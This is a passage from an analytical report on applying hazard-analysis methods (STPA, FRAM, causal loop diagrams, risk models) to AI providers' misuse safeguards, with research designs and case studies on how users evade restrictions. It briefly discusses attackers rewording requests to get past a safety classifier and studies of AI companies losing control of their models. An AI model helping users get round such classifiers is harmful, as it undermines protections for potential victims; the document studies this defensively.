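The documents also allow an executive-level safety officer to authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with the power to withdraw a model. Their table weakens this finding a little, because it also gives the safety officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The officer can therefore refuse a deployment, but the documents don't name anyone who can pause a model that staff already use. Pausing may be the harder decision, since by then people's work depends on the model.

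These are all gaps in the public record. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have assigned all of these jobs without saying so. Still, the generic developer may understate how much a single company leaves out, because the combined model can count a task as covered if one company's framework names the person responsible, even if the others don't mention it. Other analysts might also have built a different model from the same documents.

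The missing names matter most to regulators and other outsiders, who can't check whether someone does a job if they don't know whose job it is. The Avola study found a similar problem in a Dutch municipality's public register. An analyst could do the equivalent check for the invented company with little effort, by listing every action in the usage policy and the verified-access programme and asking who may take it, who may reverse it and who writes the rule behind it. The list would show, for example, whether the sales team can widen verified access for a new customer while nobody has the job of narrowing it again.

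Carlucci and colleagues also ran STPA on the generic developer. In one scenario, safety staff correctly decide to stop a model, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the harm happens before it finishes. As with the trapped gas at Moerdijk, the fault is in the design, which everyone followed.

### How safeguards drift

A control structure can be complete when analysts draw it and later weaken without anyone breaking a rule. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), was developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and addresses this problem. It is based on the fact that ordinary work varies. People take slightly more or less time and read more or less carefully, and these small variations can combine to cause serious harm even though nobody has failed.

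Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describe work as a set of functions, such as reviewing a conversation. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its timing. When one function's output supplies any of the other five aspects of a second function, variation in the first can affect the second.

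Carlucci and colleagues modeled the generic developer with six functions. One of them, setting and maintaining policies, regulates four of the others. Suppose that for months staff grant exceptions to the access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of work grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but staff make them all under the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue with false alarms, so they all loosen control. Several safeguards that used to catch problems the others missed may then start to miss the same ones.

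Suppose an attack succeeds only if three safeguards all miss it, and each independently misses 10% of attacks. One attack in 1,000 gets through. If each safeguard drifts until it misses 20%, 8 in 1,000 get through. If the three also come to miss the same attacks, 200 in 1,000 get through. Someone who checked each safeguard separately would see only that its miss rate had doubled, and might not think that urgent.

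At the hypothetical company, sales staff might obtain exceptions for large customers, policy staff might shorten the checks on applicants for verified access, and engineers might raise the score threshold for sending a conversation to review. An STPA table would not show these changes, because it would still list the same controllers with the same powers. The analysis would become outdated more suddenly if the company replaced its model with a more capable one, because the rules for reviewers were written for the old model's abilities.

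The evidence that this happens at AI companies is weak. FRAM depends on watching how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They say they haven't confirmed any of their patterns. FRAM also assumes that people are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is a poor tool for predicting what attackers will do. Leveson disagrees with FRAM more fundamentally, classing it with the linear chain-of-events models that STAMP was meant to go beyond.

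Companies can look for drift without settling that argument. Carlucci and colleagues recommend regular figures on how many exceptions there are and how old they are, how long it takes to respond to an alert, and how much work each reviewer has. They suggest that companies publish these figures in aggregate and show an auditor the details in confidence, since a full list of exceptions would also help an attacker.

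### Choosing among hazard methods

Different methods answer different questions about the same ban.

| Method | A question it suits | What analysts need |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | How could a reviewer come to ban the wrong person? | People who know who decides what, and on what information |
| FRAM | How do sensible adjustments weaken the bans over a year? | Observation of daily work |
| Causal loop diagram | Will mistaken bans level off or keep growing? | Estimates of each arrow's strength and delay |
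| Component-failure methods | What happens if the list of banned payment cards goes offline? | A design and, for probabilities, failure records |
| Quantitative risk model | Are two more reviewers worth their pay? | A probability for each step |

#### Component-failure methods

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers examine each part in turn to work out how it might fail and what would follow. With a fault tree, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods work well for parts that break independently and at random, especially where engineers have years of records. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind these methods were true, or close enough, for older electromechanical equipment. The company also has parts that suit these methods. If the list of banned cards goes offline and the software accepts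 every registration in the meantime, anyone who was banned can return. Failure analysis is a direct way to find this problem before it happens.

Failure rates don't describe reviewers' mistakes so well. A reviewer who never hears from people who were wrongly banned will make the same mistake again, and so will a classifier trained on those bans. Adding a second reviewer with the same information gives little protection. A failure rate can also be badly wrong when it leaves out how a part is used. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

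STPA's overall advantage over older methods is less certain than its advocates have claimed. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every evaluation STPA had found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. By 2026, Leveson acknowledged that there had been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses. The weaknesses she singles out, such as inexperienced STPA teams, mostly bias the comparisons toward the older methods. A reviewer less committed to STPA might also ask how many of the comparisons its supporters had run.

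Leveson considers a comparison at a fertiliser plant the most scientific so far. One expert team used STPA and another used HAZOP, an older method in which a team looks for deviations from the intended design, such as "no flow" in a pipe. Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that had contributed to the fire. Both teams found the ordinary physical failures, and Leveson reports that they differed mainly in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. The test was fair and favours STPA, but it covers one system at one plant, whose physical equipment has little in common with a usage policy.

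#### Quantitative risk models

STPA doesn't show which hazard to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they reduced to about 30 general types. They declined to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often anything happens. A company with a limited budget still has to rank them, and this need is the best argument for a quantitative model.

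Suppose 100 people a month try to use the model for a break-in. The classifier misses 10% of them, reviewers catch only half of those in time, and 20% of the rest succeed. The expected number of break-ins is

100 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1 a month.

If two more reviewers would halve the share that reviewers miss, they would prevent one break-in every two months, and managers can compare that benefit with the reviewers' pay. This estimate can go wrong because each probability has to apply to the people who got through the earlier steps. People who can beat the classifier are probably more skilled than average. If 60% of them succeed instead of 20%, the company should expect three break-ins a month.

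Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative models for their own subject, a company losing control of its AI. There is no agreed list of the steps by which this might happen, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. They think such models are more promising for criminal hacking, where security specialists have catalogued attackers' methods and collected decades of evidence. Quantitative models are therefore reasonable for the hacking restrictions, provided the company publishes the range of its guesses as well as the result.

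#### Causal loop diagrams

An analyst using STPA can find the missing appeal form but can't tell from the control structure how much harm its absence will do. A causal loop diagram adds the reinforcing loop in which retraining the classifier on mistaken bans causes more of them. If each mistaken ban leads to an average of 0.3 more after retraining, the company's monthly total rises from 40 and levels off at 40/(1 − 0.3), or about 57. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total levels off at 400, and adding the appeal form becomes the company's most urgent repair.

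Causal loop diagrams are also better at including things that nobody at the company controls. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary of an STPA around the parts that the designers have some control over, which leaves out a competitor's open-weight model. An analyst can treat that model as part of the environment, but STPA will mainly show how an attacker could get this company's help, not whether the attacker needs it. Finding out whether the ban reduces break-ins overall requires combining the two methods or using another.

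STPA is stronger for deciding who should do what. It identifies people, such as managers, who can be given a deadline or a budget, which an arrow from "mistaken bans" to "strictness" does not. Analysts can also start without data and before a measure exists, when changes are cheapest, and Leveson recommends STPA for deliberate harm as well as accidents. For the account ban, it makes sense to begin with STPA and then estimate numbers for the few scenarios that look serious.

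#### Limits of STPA for AI

Work on STPA for AI systems is at an early stage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) provides a set of prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes around a control loop. So far the prompts cover a simple type of control system and don't fully address systems with several AI agents or systems with no single controller. Many important questions about misuse involve systems with no single controller, since no one controls all the companies whose models an attacker could try.

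Finding a hazard is also only useful if someone acts on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that in many famous disasters people knew about the danger beforehand. Some of the engineers and contractors on the Challenger space shuttle knew that cold could make its seals fail, but the organisation didn't bring that knowledge together and act on it. In principle, an STPA control structure includes managers, so an analyst should notice if warnings don't reach them, but the managers who commission an analysis can leave themselves out of it. To guard against this, the invented company could decide before the work starts which manager must answer each finding and by what date.

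## Testing a map and measuring a measure's net effect

Before paying for a new appeal form or a second review team, a manager may reasonably ask whether the map behind the proposal is right. To test it, the company can have several analysts map the same measure separately and compare the results, look for evidence behind each arrow, and use the map to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Even a map that passes all three tests doesn't show how much harm the measure prevents. Estimating that requires a separate calculation and data on what people do after a refusal.

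### Agreement between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods, which they say still depend on an analyst's judgements but let others check them. That is a fair defence, but it offers little help to a company that hires one analyst and never has those judgements checked.

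Few studies have measured how much analysts differ. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports one such test. Researchers trained 30 people working in safety or related fields to use AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, then had them analyse the same accident twice, four weeks apart. The accident was a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. AcciMap sorts the causes of an accident into levels, such as government, management and equipment, and joins them with arrows. STAMP-CAST applies the same theory as STPA to past accidents. AcciNet is a newer method based on a network of tasks. The researchers compared each analyst's two attempts, and compared ten of the analysts with one another. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 means identical analyses, 0.8 means strong agreement and 0 means no relationship.

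| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Arrows were the least reproducible part of the maps. With AcciMap, a typical pair of analysts put 57% of the causes at the same level, but only 27% of the arrows one analyst drew also appeared in the other's map. Analysts who repeated their own analysis after four weeks reproduced 36% of their arrows on average.

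STAMP-CAST's better score is weak evidence that analysts would draw similar control structures, because the researchers gave every participant a finished one and expected lower agreement if participants had built their own. They also supplied the list of causes for all three methods. Experts might agree more, though, since only two of the 30 participants had rated their knowledge of STAMP-CAST as medium or high before the training.

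Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) ran a narrower test of STPA itself in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. They checked whether analysts repeated their own results and whether those results matched an expert benchmark. STPA performed weakly to moderately on both checks, no better than two other methods, although it produced the longest list of risks. A long list helps coverage, the benefit Leveson and Thomas claim for STPA, but a second analyst might still write a different one.

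Different workshops on the same question can also produce different causal loop diagrams. *Policy options for surgical mentoring* (Broekhuizen, Ifeanyichi and colleagues, 2021) describes four workshops in Zambia, with 61 people in total, on how to keep specialist surgeons mentoring staff at district hospitals. Any two of the resulting diagrams shared between 38% and 72% of their factors. The 72% overlap involved the diagram from Lusaka, where the workshop began with a diagram drawn from the other three. Those three workshops all started from the same simple sketch, yet any two of their diagrams shared only 38% to 51% of their factors. The merged diagram had 119 factors, of which 45 came up in at least two workshops and 12 in all four.

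These percentages cover only the factors, not the arrows, and they depend on reviewers judging whether differently worded factors mean the same thing. The two reviewers agreed on only 54% of the matches for one pair of diagrams and on 95% for another. The groups also had different jobs. Senior hospital specialists and district nurses probably know different things, so some of the variation is useful information and some is noise. To separate the two, researchers would need to run the workshop with several similar groups.

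Combining analyses may help, though researchers disagree. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as fast as it adds real findings. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis*, a study of another risk assessment method, found that individuals did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. Specialists also thought some of the supposed false alarms might be credible risks.

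It makes sense for the invented company to pool its analysts' lists of hazards, because a false hazard takes an hour to dismiss and a missed one may allow a break-in. Drawing loops needs a stricter method, since one false arrow can add a loop to the map that doesn't exist in the system. The company should have at least two people draw the arrows separately before they talk, and treat every arrow that only one of them drew as an open question.

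### Evidence for each arrow

The Zambian study also shows how much a single arrow can matter. In the merged diagram, benefits to patients appeared as an obstacle to mentoring. Broekhuizen and colleagues traced this to the district hospital, which gave surgery a lower priority because better surgery left fewer patients waiting. Its managers then took less part in review meetings, and mentoring became less effective. When the researchers removed the arrow from the hospital's priorities to the meetings, the obstacle disappeared. They acknowledge that clinical evidence doesn't yet support their results, which makes the results comparable to expert opinion. An analyst with limited time should start by testing arrows like that one, whose removal would change the recommendation.

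*Triangulation for causal loop diagrams*, by Uleman, Luijten and colleagues, offers a more thorough procedure and applies it to mood problems in healthy adults. *Using Multiple Sources of Evidence to Create Better Models*, a summary of the work, describes the steps. A group of experts agreed on a diagram, then searched the scientific literature for evidence on each arrow. They removed unsupported arrows or labelled them "hypothetical". An algorithm then looked for causal links in repeated measurements of 410 people in their thirties, and the experts revised the diagram again. Its feedback loops changed as a result.

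The company could copy the first two steps. The third step needs repeated measurements of the same people, and nobody has a panel of attackers who report what they did after each refusal.

An easier rule is to count how many people mention an arrow. *Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a study in Ethiopia, kept an arrow only if at least three participants reported it across at least two separate interviews or discussions. This removes one person's hunches, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. For example, all the company's reviewers might say that bans rarely hit penetration testers, because none of them hears from the people they ban.

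Whichever rule analysts use, readers should be able to see where an arrow came from. For *Strengthening a weak link*, Jalali and Beaulieu checked whether 72 articles showed this and plainly stated how the diagram was made. Carlucci and colleagues' method for reviewing safety frameworks has the useful labels "evidenced", "violated" and "unknown", and each unknown becomes a request for disclosure. On the hacking map, the arrow from a ban to an attacker's loss of access would be labelled "violated" if paid testers regained access within an hour using a second payment card. The arrow from departing security professionals to better open-weight models would be labelled "unknown".

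### Predictions that can fail

A prediction tests a map only if the analyst writes it down in advance, along with the result that would count against the map.

According to the earlier STPA of the account ban, 20% of bans, or 40 a month, are mistaken, and only two of those 40 people appeal successfully. The company now plans an appeal form that works without an account. Predicting that appeals will rise would barely test the map, because an easier form would attract more appeals, including from attackers, however accurate the bans were. A better prediction is that successful appeals will rise from two a month to at least 20 within three months.

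That prediction could fail even if the map is right, for example because testers didn't hear about the form. So the company can also have someone outside the review team recheck 100 randomly chosen bans, asking users for evidence of permission where necessary. The map implies that about 20 will be mistaken. If the recheck finds two, the map is wrong about the reviewers, and retraining the classifier on their decisions is less dangerous than it looked.

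### Four outcomes and a formula

A map can accurately describe a measure that does no good. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that current AI rules lead each company to reduce the hazards in its own component, and that these reductions may not reduce harm overall. It compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the levee failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

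A measure's net effect is the change in total harm after all responses to it. A simple formula for the reduction needs four numbers:

- c is the share of harmful activity that the measure covers.
- b is the share of the covered activity that it blocks.
- d is the share of the blocked activity that continues by any route, such as rewording, a new account or another model.
- h is how harmful the continuing activity is, relative to before.

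Set the harm without the measure at 1. The measure blocks c × b of it, so 1 − cb remains. Of the blocked part, a share d continues at h times its former harm, which adds back cb × d × h. Total harm is then 1 − cb + cbdh, and the proportional reduction is

c × b × (1 − d × h).

If the measure covers 80% of harmful activity and blocks 75% of that, the intended cut is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The actual result depends on d and h, and falls into one of four categories.

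| Outcome | Total harm | Example with c = 0.8 and b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Falls by about the intended amount | Nobody continues (d = 0): harm falls 60% |
| Partly offset | Falls by clearly less | Half continues, equally harmful (d = 0.5, h = 1): harm falls 30% |
| Fully offset | Stays the same | Half continues, twice as harmful (d = 0.5, h = 2): no change |
| Reversed | Rises | Half continues, 2.4 times as harmful (d = 0.5, h = 2.4): harm rises 12% |

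Harm can stay unchanged either because a classifier blocks nothing or because feedback fully offsets its effect. Engineers can repair a weak classifier, but in the second case even a perfect one would not reduce harm.

In this formula, harm rises only when d × h exceeds 1. Because d is the share of blocked activity that continues, it can't exceed 1, so a measure can increase harm only if the continuing activity becomes more harmful than it was before. This could happen if a banned attacker moves to a model with no safeguards and gets help that the company's model would have refused even before the policy.

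The values of c and b affect how large the result is, but not whether it is good or bad. If d × h is 1.2, improving the classifier so that it blocks 90% instead of 75% increases the rise in harm from 12% to 14.4%, but engineers who see only block rates would report an improvement.

The value of c depends on how the company worded the harm. If the harm is break-ins carried out with the company's own model, c may be close to 1. If it is break-ins by any means, and attackers use the model in 5% of them, c is at most 0.05 and the intended cut is below 4%.

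Blocked activity also has to be weighted by harm, because the people who persist are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the classifier blocks 100 attackers, of whom 90 would each have done one unit of damage and ten would each have done nine, and only those ten persist. By headcount, d is 0.1 and the measure appears to keep 90% of its effect. But those ten account for 90 of the 180 units of damage, so the correct d is 0.5.

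Most companies will have only rough guesses for d and h. If d lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and h between 0.7 and 1.3, the result in this example ranges from a 47% fall in harm to a 2% rise. That range is too wide to decide whether to keep the policy, but it is a good reason to study what people do after a refusal before spending more on the classifier. Deciding in advance what value of d × h would lead to a redesign also helps. Rismani and colleagues found that the AI ethics measures they reviewed came with little guidance on what score should prompt a change.

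The formula leaves out harm to legitimate users, and that harm can raise the total even when d × h is below 1. It also leaves out people the policy deters from asking, which makes its estimate too pessimistic. Finally, it treats the four numbers as fixed, but a feedback loop changes them over time by an amount that depends on the loop's gain.

### Showing that a loop is closed

To show that a response feeds back on a measure, an analyst needs evidence for every link in the causal chain. The evidence must also show that the events happened in the right order, with plausible delays, and that the response in turn affected the measure or the conditions it works in.

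One example is the loop in which forum users share a wording that gets past the classifier and engineers retrain the classifier to catch it. Evidence for the links would include the forum post, requests that use the wording, reviewers' decisions on those requests, and the same requests among the new training examples. If reviewers never see the requests, the loop is open, even if the forum is active.

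The dates can also rule out the loop. If the loop exists, requests with the new wording should become common after the post, and forum users should start looking for a replacement after the retraining. If the wording was already common a month before the post, people got it from somewhere else.

The return effect is the hardest part to establish. Engineers who retrain the classifier on the first of every month would have done so without the forum, so the date of the retraining is not evidence that the forum had an effect. The analyst has to show that the forum's wording changed the new classifier, perhaps by training a second version without examples of that wording and comparing the two. Sometimes the return effect changes the measure's surroundings but not its rules. If security professionals leave, the company may have less money for reviewers, who then catch fewer attackers under the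 same written policy.

Correlations can easily mislead here. A heating system with a good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days and keeps the room at 20 degrees, so fuel use shows no relationship with room temperature and heating might seem not to work. Similarly, if a company tightens its filter whenever misuse threatens to rise, misuse may stay flat and the filter may seem to do nothing. Misuse and filter strictness can also rise together without either causing the other. For example, a news story about AI and hacking may attract curious attackers and, separately, frighten managers into tightening the filter. *Bridging system dynamics and causal epidemiology* recommends that modellers state their causal assumptions explicitly. Here, an analyst who read the correlation as causal would have to state the assumption that no outside event drove both.

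The most convincing test is to interrupt the loop. The company could delay retraining in randomly chosen weeks and see whether forum users produce fewer new wordings afterward. If they produce just as many, something other than retraining is causing the new wordings. Attackers could use known wordings for a little longer during the delays, so the company should run the test only on requests that could do little damage.

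### Three research designs

Comparing harm before and after a policy isn't enough to find its net effect, because the number of break-ins changes for many other reasons. Each of the following designs estimates what would have happened without the policy.

#### Difference-in-differences

In a difference-in-differences study, researchers compare the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group it doesn't. Suppose the company applies stricter rules to accounts in one country first. Successful misuse requests there fall from 200 a month to 190, while in a similar country without the change they rise from 200 to 220. A before-and-after comparison shows a reduction of 10 requests a month. The difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 30, because it assumes that requests in the first country would also have risen to 220 without the stricter rules.

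That assumption can't be tested directly, although it is more believable if the two countries' monthly counts rose and fell together for a year or two beforehand. Displacement causes a different problem. Suppose both countries would have stayed at 200 requests a month, and the policy only leads users in the first country to send ten of theirs through a connection that appears to be in the second. The first country falls to 190 and the second rises to 210. Researchers would estimate a reduction of 20, even though total misuse hasn't changed. They need a comparison group that the restricted users can't easily join. The next section includes a study that used this design on Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT.

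For a usage policy, the design is best at detecting fairly quick changes in behaviour recorded in both places, such as applications for verified access or downloads of software that hides a user's location.

#### Synthetic control

If the company changes its policy everywhere on the same day, it has no unaffected customers to compare. Researchers can instead build a synthetic control, which is a combination of several unaffected cases, weighted to match the affected case's history. Studies of age-verification laws, which the next section covers, have used synthetic controls.

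Here the researchers might count how often hacking forums recommend each of ten hosted models. They find that half of model A's count, plus 30% of B's and 20% of C's, closely tracked the count for the company's model for two years. After the policy change, A, B and C get 40, 60 and 50 recommendations a month, so the weighted sum is 20 + 18 + 10, or 48. The company's model gets 30, so the estimated effect is 18 fewer recommendations a month.

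To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeat the exercise for each of the other nine models, pretending that its policy changed on the same date. If three of them also have gaps of about 18, the result isn't convincing. Even if the company's gap is the largest of the ten, it would be the largest by luck one time in ten.

Displacement is again a problem, because attackers who leave the company may raise the counts for A, B and C and make the policy look more effective than it was. The pace of AI development is also a problem, because the method needs a long and stable history and two years may span several generations of each model. The result would also be about attackers' preferences, which may not track break-ins.

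#### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the company introduces the policy to one group of accounts after another, in random order. It might divide its accounts into 12 groups and apply a stricter blocking score to one more group each week. Because the order is random, the early and late groups should be alike on average, so the company doesn't have to assume that outcomes for two countries or ten models would have followed the same trend without the policy.

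This is the best of the three designs for measuring burdens on legitimate users. The company can compare how many accounts in each group lose replies, appeal, apply for verified access or stop paying. It can also count the people who reword a blocked request and get through, which is part of d.

To keep the groups separate, the company should assign linked accounts to the same group. Otherwise, an attacker with accounts in several groups will use the one that still works. Forum posts reach everyone, so a rollout by account can't measure how a wording spreads. A stricter score for one twelfth of customers is also unlikely to provoke the reaction from competitors or newspapers that a change for all of them might.

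Serious harm is usually too rare for a rollout to show whether a measure reduces it. Even if police could trace every break-in to an account, the company might find 20 break-ins linked to accounts without the stricter score and 14 linked to an equal number of accounts with it. That would be a 30% reduction, but chance often produces a gap of six between counts this small. The rollout also raises an ethical objection, because attackers in the late groups keep their access for up to 11 more weeks. The objection is weaker if the engineers would have introduced the change gradually anyway, to catch faults.

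### Data that only providers hold

An outsider trying to estimate the formula's four numbers for the invented company would lack much of the operational data. Carlucci and colleagues had the same problem with their generic developer.

| Number | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| c, share covered | Investigations of break-ins, matched to model logs | Investigators and the provider |
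| b, share blocked | Blocked requests, and a random sample of those that passed | The provider |
| d, share that continues | Repeated attempts, linked accounts, use of other services | Each provider for its own service; usually nobody for downloaded models |
| h, relative harm | Damage done by people who continued | Victims, police and insurers, if they know a model was involved |

Only the provider has the blocked text, the classifier's scores, the reviewers' decisions, the payment and device details that link accounts, and the exact dates when engineers changed a threshold. Outsiders can test the classifier with their own requests, but they can't tell how typical those requests are.

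The provider's records aren't enough either, because the company can see a banned user return with a new card but can't see the same person open an account with a competitor. Two companies could find such people by comparing records, but they would be sharing personal data about users who may have done nothing wrong. As a compromise, each company could run an agreed analysis on its own records and share only the totals.

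Some useful disclosures would do the provider little harm. If it published the date of each change to its blocking rules, and whether the change made them stricter or looser, outside researchers could look for effects in forum posts, incident reports and downloads of open-weight models. If it kept the scores secret, attackers would learn little that they couldn't find out by trying. Before each change, the provider also has to decide which logs to keep, because it can't compare behaviour before and after without the earlier records.

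## Users who evade a restriction or move elsewhere

The best measurements of how much blocked activity continues elsewhere come from adult websites in the United States, where a market-research firm was already recording people's browsing when some of the sites blocked them. The subject is far from AI, but these visitors had much the same choices as someone whose request a hosted model refuses. They could get around the block, go to a provider without one, or stop.

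### Age checks on adult websites

Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 requiring adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured how people's viewing changed in 15 of these states. Their data came from Comscore, whose panel members let it record the websites they visit on about 550,000 computers and phones. The recording continues when a user turns on a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing states where Pornhub had closed with states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to 8 weeks after. The table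 shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the top 25 sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| It continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| It moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| It ended | 10 |

The restrictions covered only 50% of viewing time, and 20% of that time ended, so the overall reduction was 10%. In the net-effect formula, c is 0.5, d is 0.8, and b and h are both 1.

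Each factor needs a different remedy. If courts forced every site to comply, and the newly covered visitors behaved like Pornhub's, the overall reduction would rise to between 20% and 40%. The figure would depend on whether the people who now switch sites used VPNs instead or gave up. Brown and colleagues also discuss age checks built into phones or computers. These could work even when someone uses a VPN, but they would do nothing about sites that ignore the law.

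#### How much of this was VPN use

The 30-hour figure is the least certain of the four. Comscore doesn't record whether a VPN is on, so the researchers inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites. Their definition also counts adults who legally proved their age at a site that offered a check. They consider this unimportant because Pornhub, which they write accounts for the "vast majority" of time on compliant sites, offered no such check in nearly all the states they studied.

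Their figures don't support that. The average device spent 2.39 minutes a week on compliant sites, of which 1.40 minutes (59%) were on Pornhub. About 46% of the time on Pornhub continued after it closed, or roughly 14 of the 100 hours. The other 16 or so were on sites where visitors might have shown an identity document instead of using a VPN. Some of those sites may also have begun checking ages after the study period, since the researchers decided which sites complied partly from tests they ran in May 2026. The VPN figure is therefore probably between 14 and 30 hours. The overall reduction of 10% doesn't depend on this.

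#### What the study can't say about minors

The laws were meant to protect minors, but everyone in the panel was an adult, so the 10 hours of viewing that ended were hours the laws allowed. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about teenagers and found conflicting evidence, which they call inconclusive. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on desktop computers fell further in households with children than in other households, perhaps because children had done some of that viewing.

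The panel also misses private browsing windows, and 87% of its devices are desktops or laptops, while Pornhub says about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The exact percentages therefore may not hold for the whole country. The general pattern is more reliable, because the researchers found both evasion and switching in every group they examined, and total viewing did not fall by more than 15% in any group.

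#### Evidence from searches

Search data also suggest that users evade restrictions or move elsewhere. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state, to compare states that passed age verification laws with synthetic controls built from states without them. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main noncompliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Lang and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, and the results held under many different modelling choices.

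The 51% fall in searches for the compliant site and the 48% rise for the noncompliant one don't mean that almost everybody switched, because the percentages have different starting points. If a state had 1,000 searches for the compliant site and 300 for the noncompliant one, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain only 144. The rise in VPN searches doesn't measure the share of people who evaded the law either, because someone can search for a VPN once and use it for a year.

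VPNs can also distort the search figures. Brown and colleagues point out that Google assigns searches to places by the user's apparent location. A Texan who turns on a VPN before searching for Pornhub therefore disappears from the Texas figures and looks like someone who lost interest. State totals also don't include searchers' ages, so they can't show whether the laws affected any minors.

#### Whether a loop closed

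Neither study shows that users' evasion led to a change in the laws. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, but both sites were ignoring the law whether or not Pornhub's visitors moved to them. An analyst would need evidence that the move prompted the lawsuit to count it as feedback from users.

The industry's response did affect the law briefly. A trade association for adult businesses challenged the Texas law in court, and in September 2023 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement. The order ended that November, less than three months later, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025. This was a feedback loop, since the law prompted a lawsuit that changed its enforcement, but the loop ran through companies rather than users.

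### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train it. The authority lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The technology was at an early stage, but the block is a rare case of a whole country losing access to a popular AI system overnight, and two economists studied it twice.

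Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) finished *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the block was still in force. They followed over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block began and then recovered.

That figure refers only to the chance that a developer published a release, meaning a packaged version of a program for other people to install, on a given day. The chance was about 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points, but only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The paper's main table gives 16 estimates of the block's effect, covering four measures of activity, two groups of users and two periods, and only this one is statistically significant. If the block had no effect, 16 independent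 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.8 significant results on average.

In the replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) reached a different conclusion. They used a larger sample of over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant effect on overall output and no systematic change in experienced developers' total output, although experienced developers became slightly less likely to close reported problems in a project.

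In the first two business days without ChatGPT, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these developers had been losing time to wrong answers from the chatbot, but can't rule out that the chatbot had just been a distraction.

An analyst who drew an arrow from "block" to "lower output among developers" in April 2023 should have revised it in June 2024, after the same two researchers studied the same event with more data and no longer reported their headline result. The newer study is more careful because they also checked whether testing many outcomes could have produced its findings by chance, but it still covers only a few days before Easter.

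#### Evidence of evasion in Italy

Both papers used Google searches for VPNs and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, as signs of evasion. Both measures rose in Italy after the block. The first paper treated this as clear evidence of evasion, while the second called it "tentative". The more cautious wording is right, because neither measure shows what people did once they had hidden their location. Some developers may also have had no need to evade the block, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, was available throughout. The Italian data therefore can't supply a value for d.

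The block in Italy put pressure on OpenAI, which addressed the authority's concerns, and the authority then lifted the block. This feedback loop worked as the authority intended. Users' evasion would have formed a separate loop if the authority had responded to it, for example by ordering a stricter block, but neither paper reports such a response.

### Unofficial resellers of model access

Some AI companies don't sell access to their models in certain countries. OpenAI's programming interface, for instance, isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Unofficial resellers claim to supply the same models anyway. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated these resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* and found many AI researchers among their customers.

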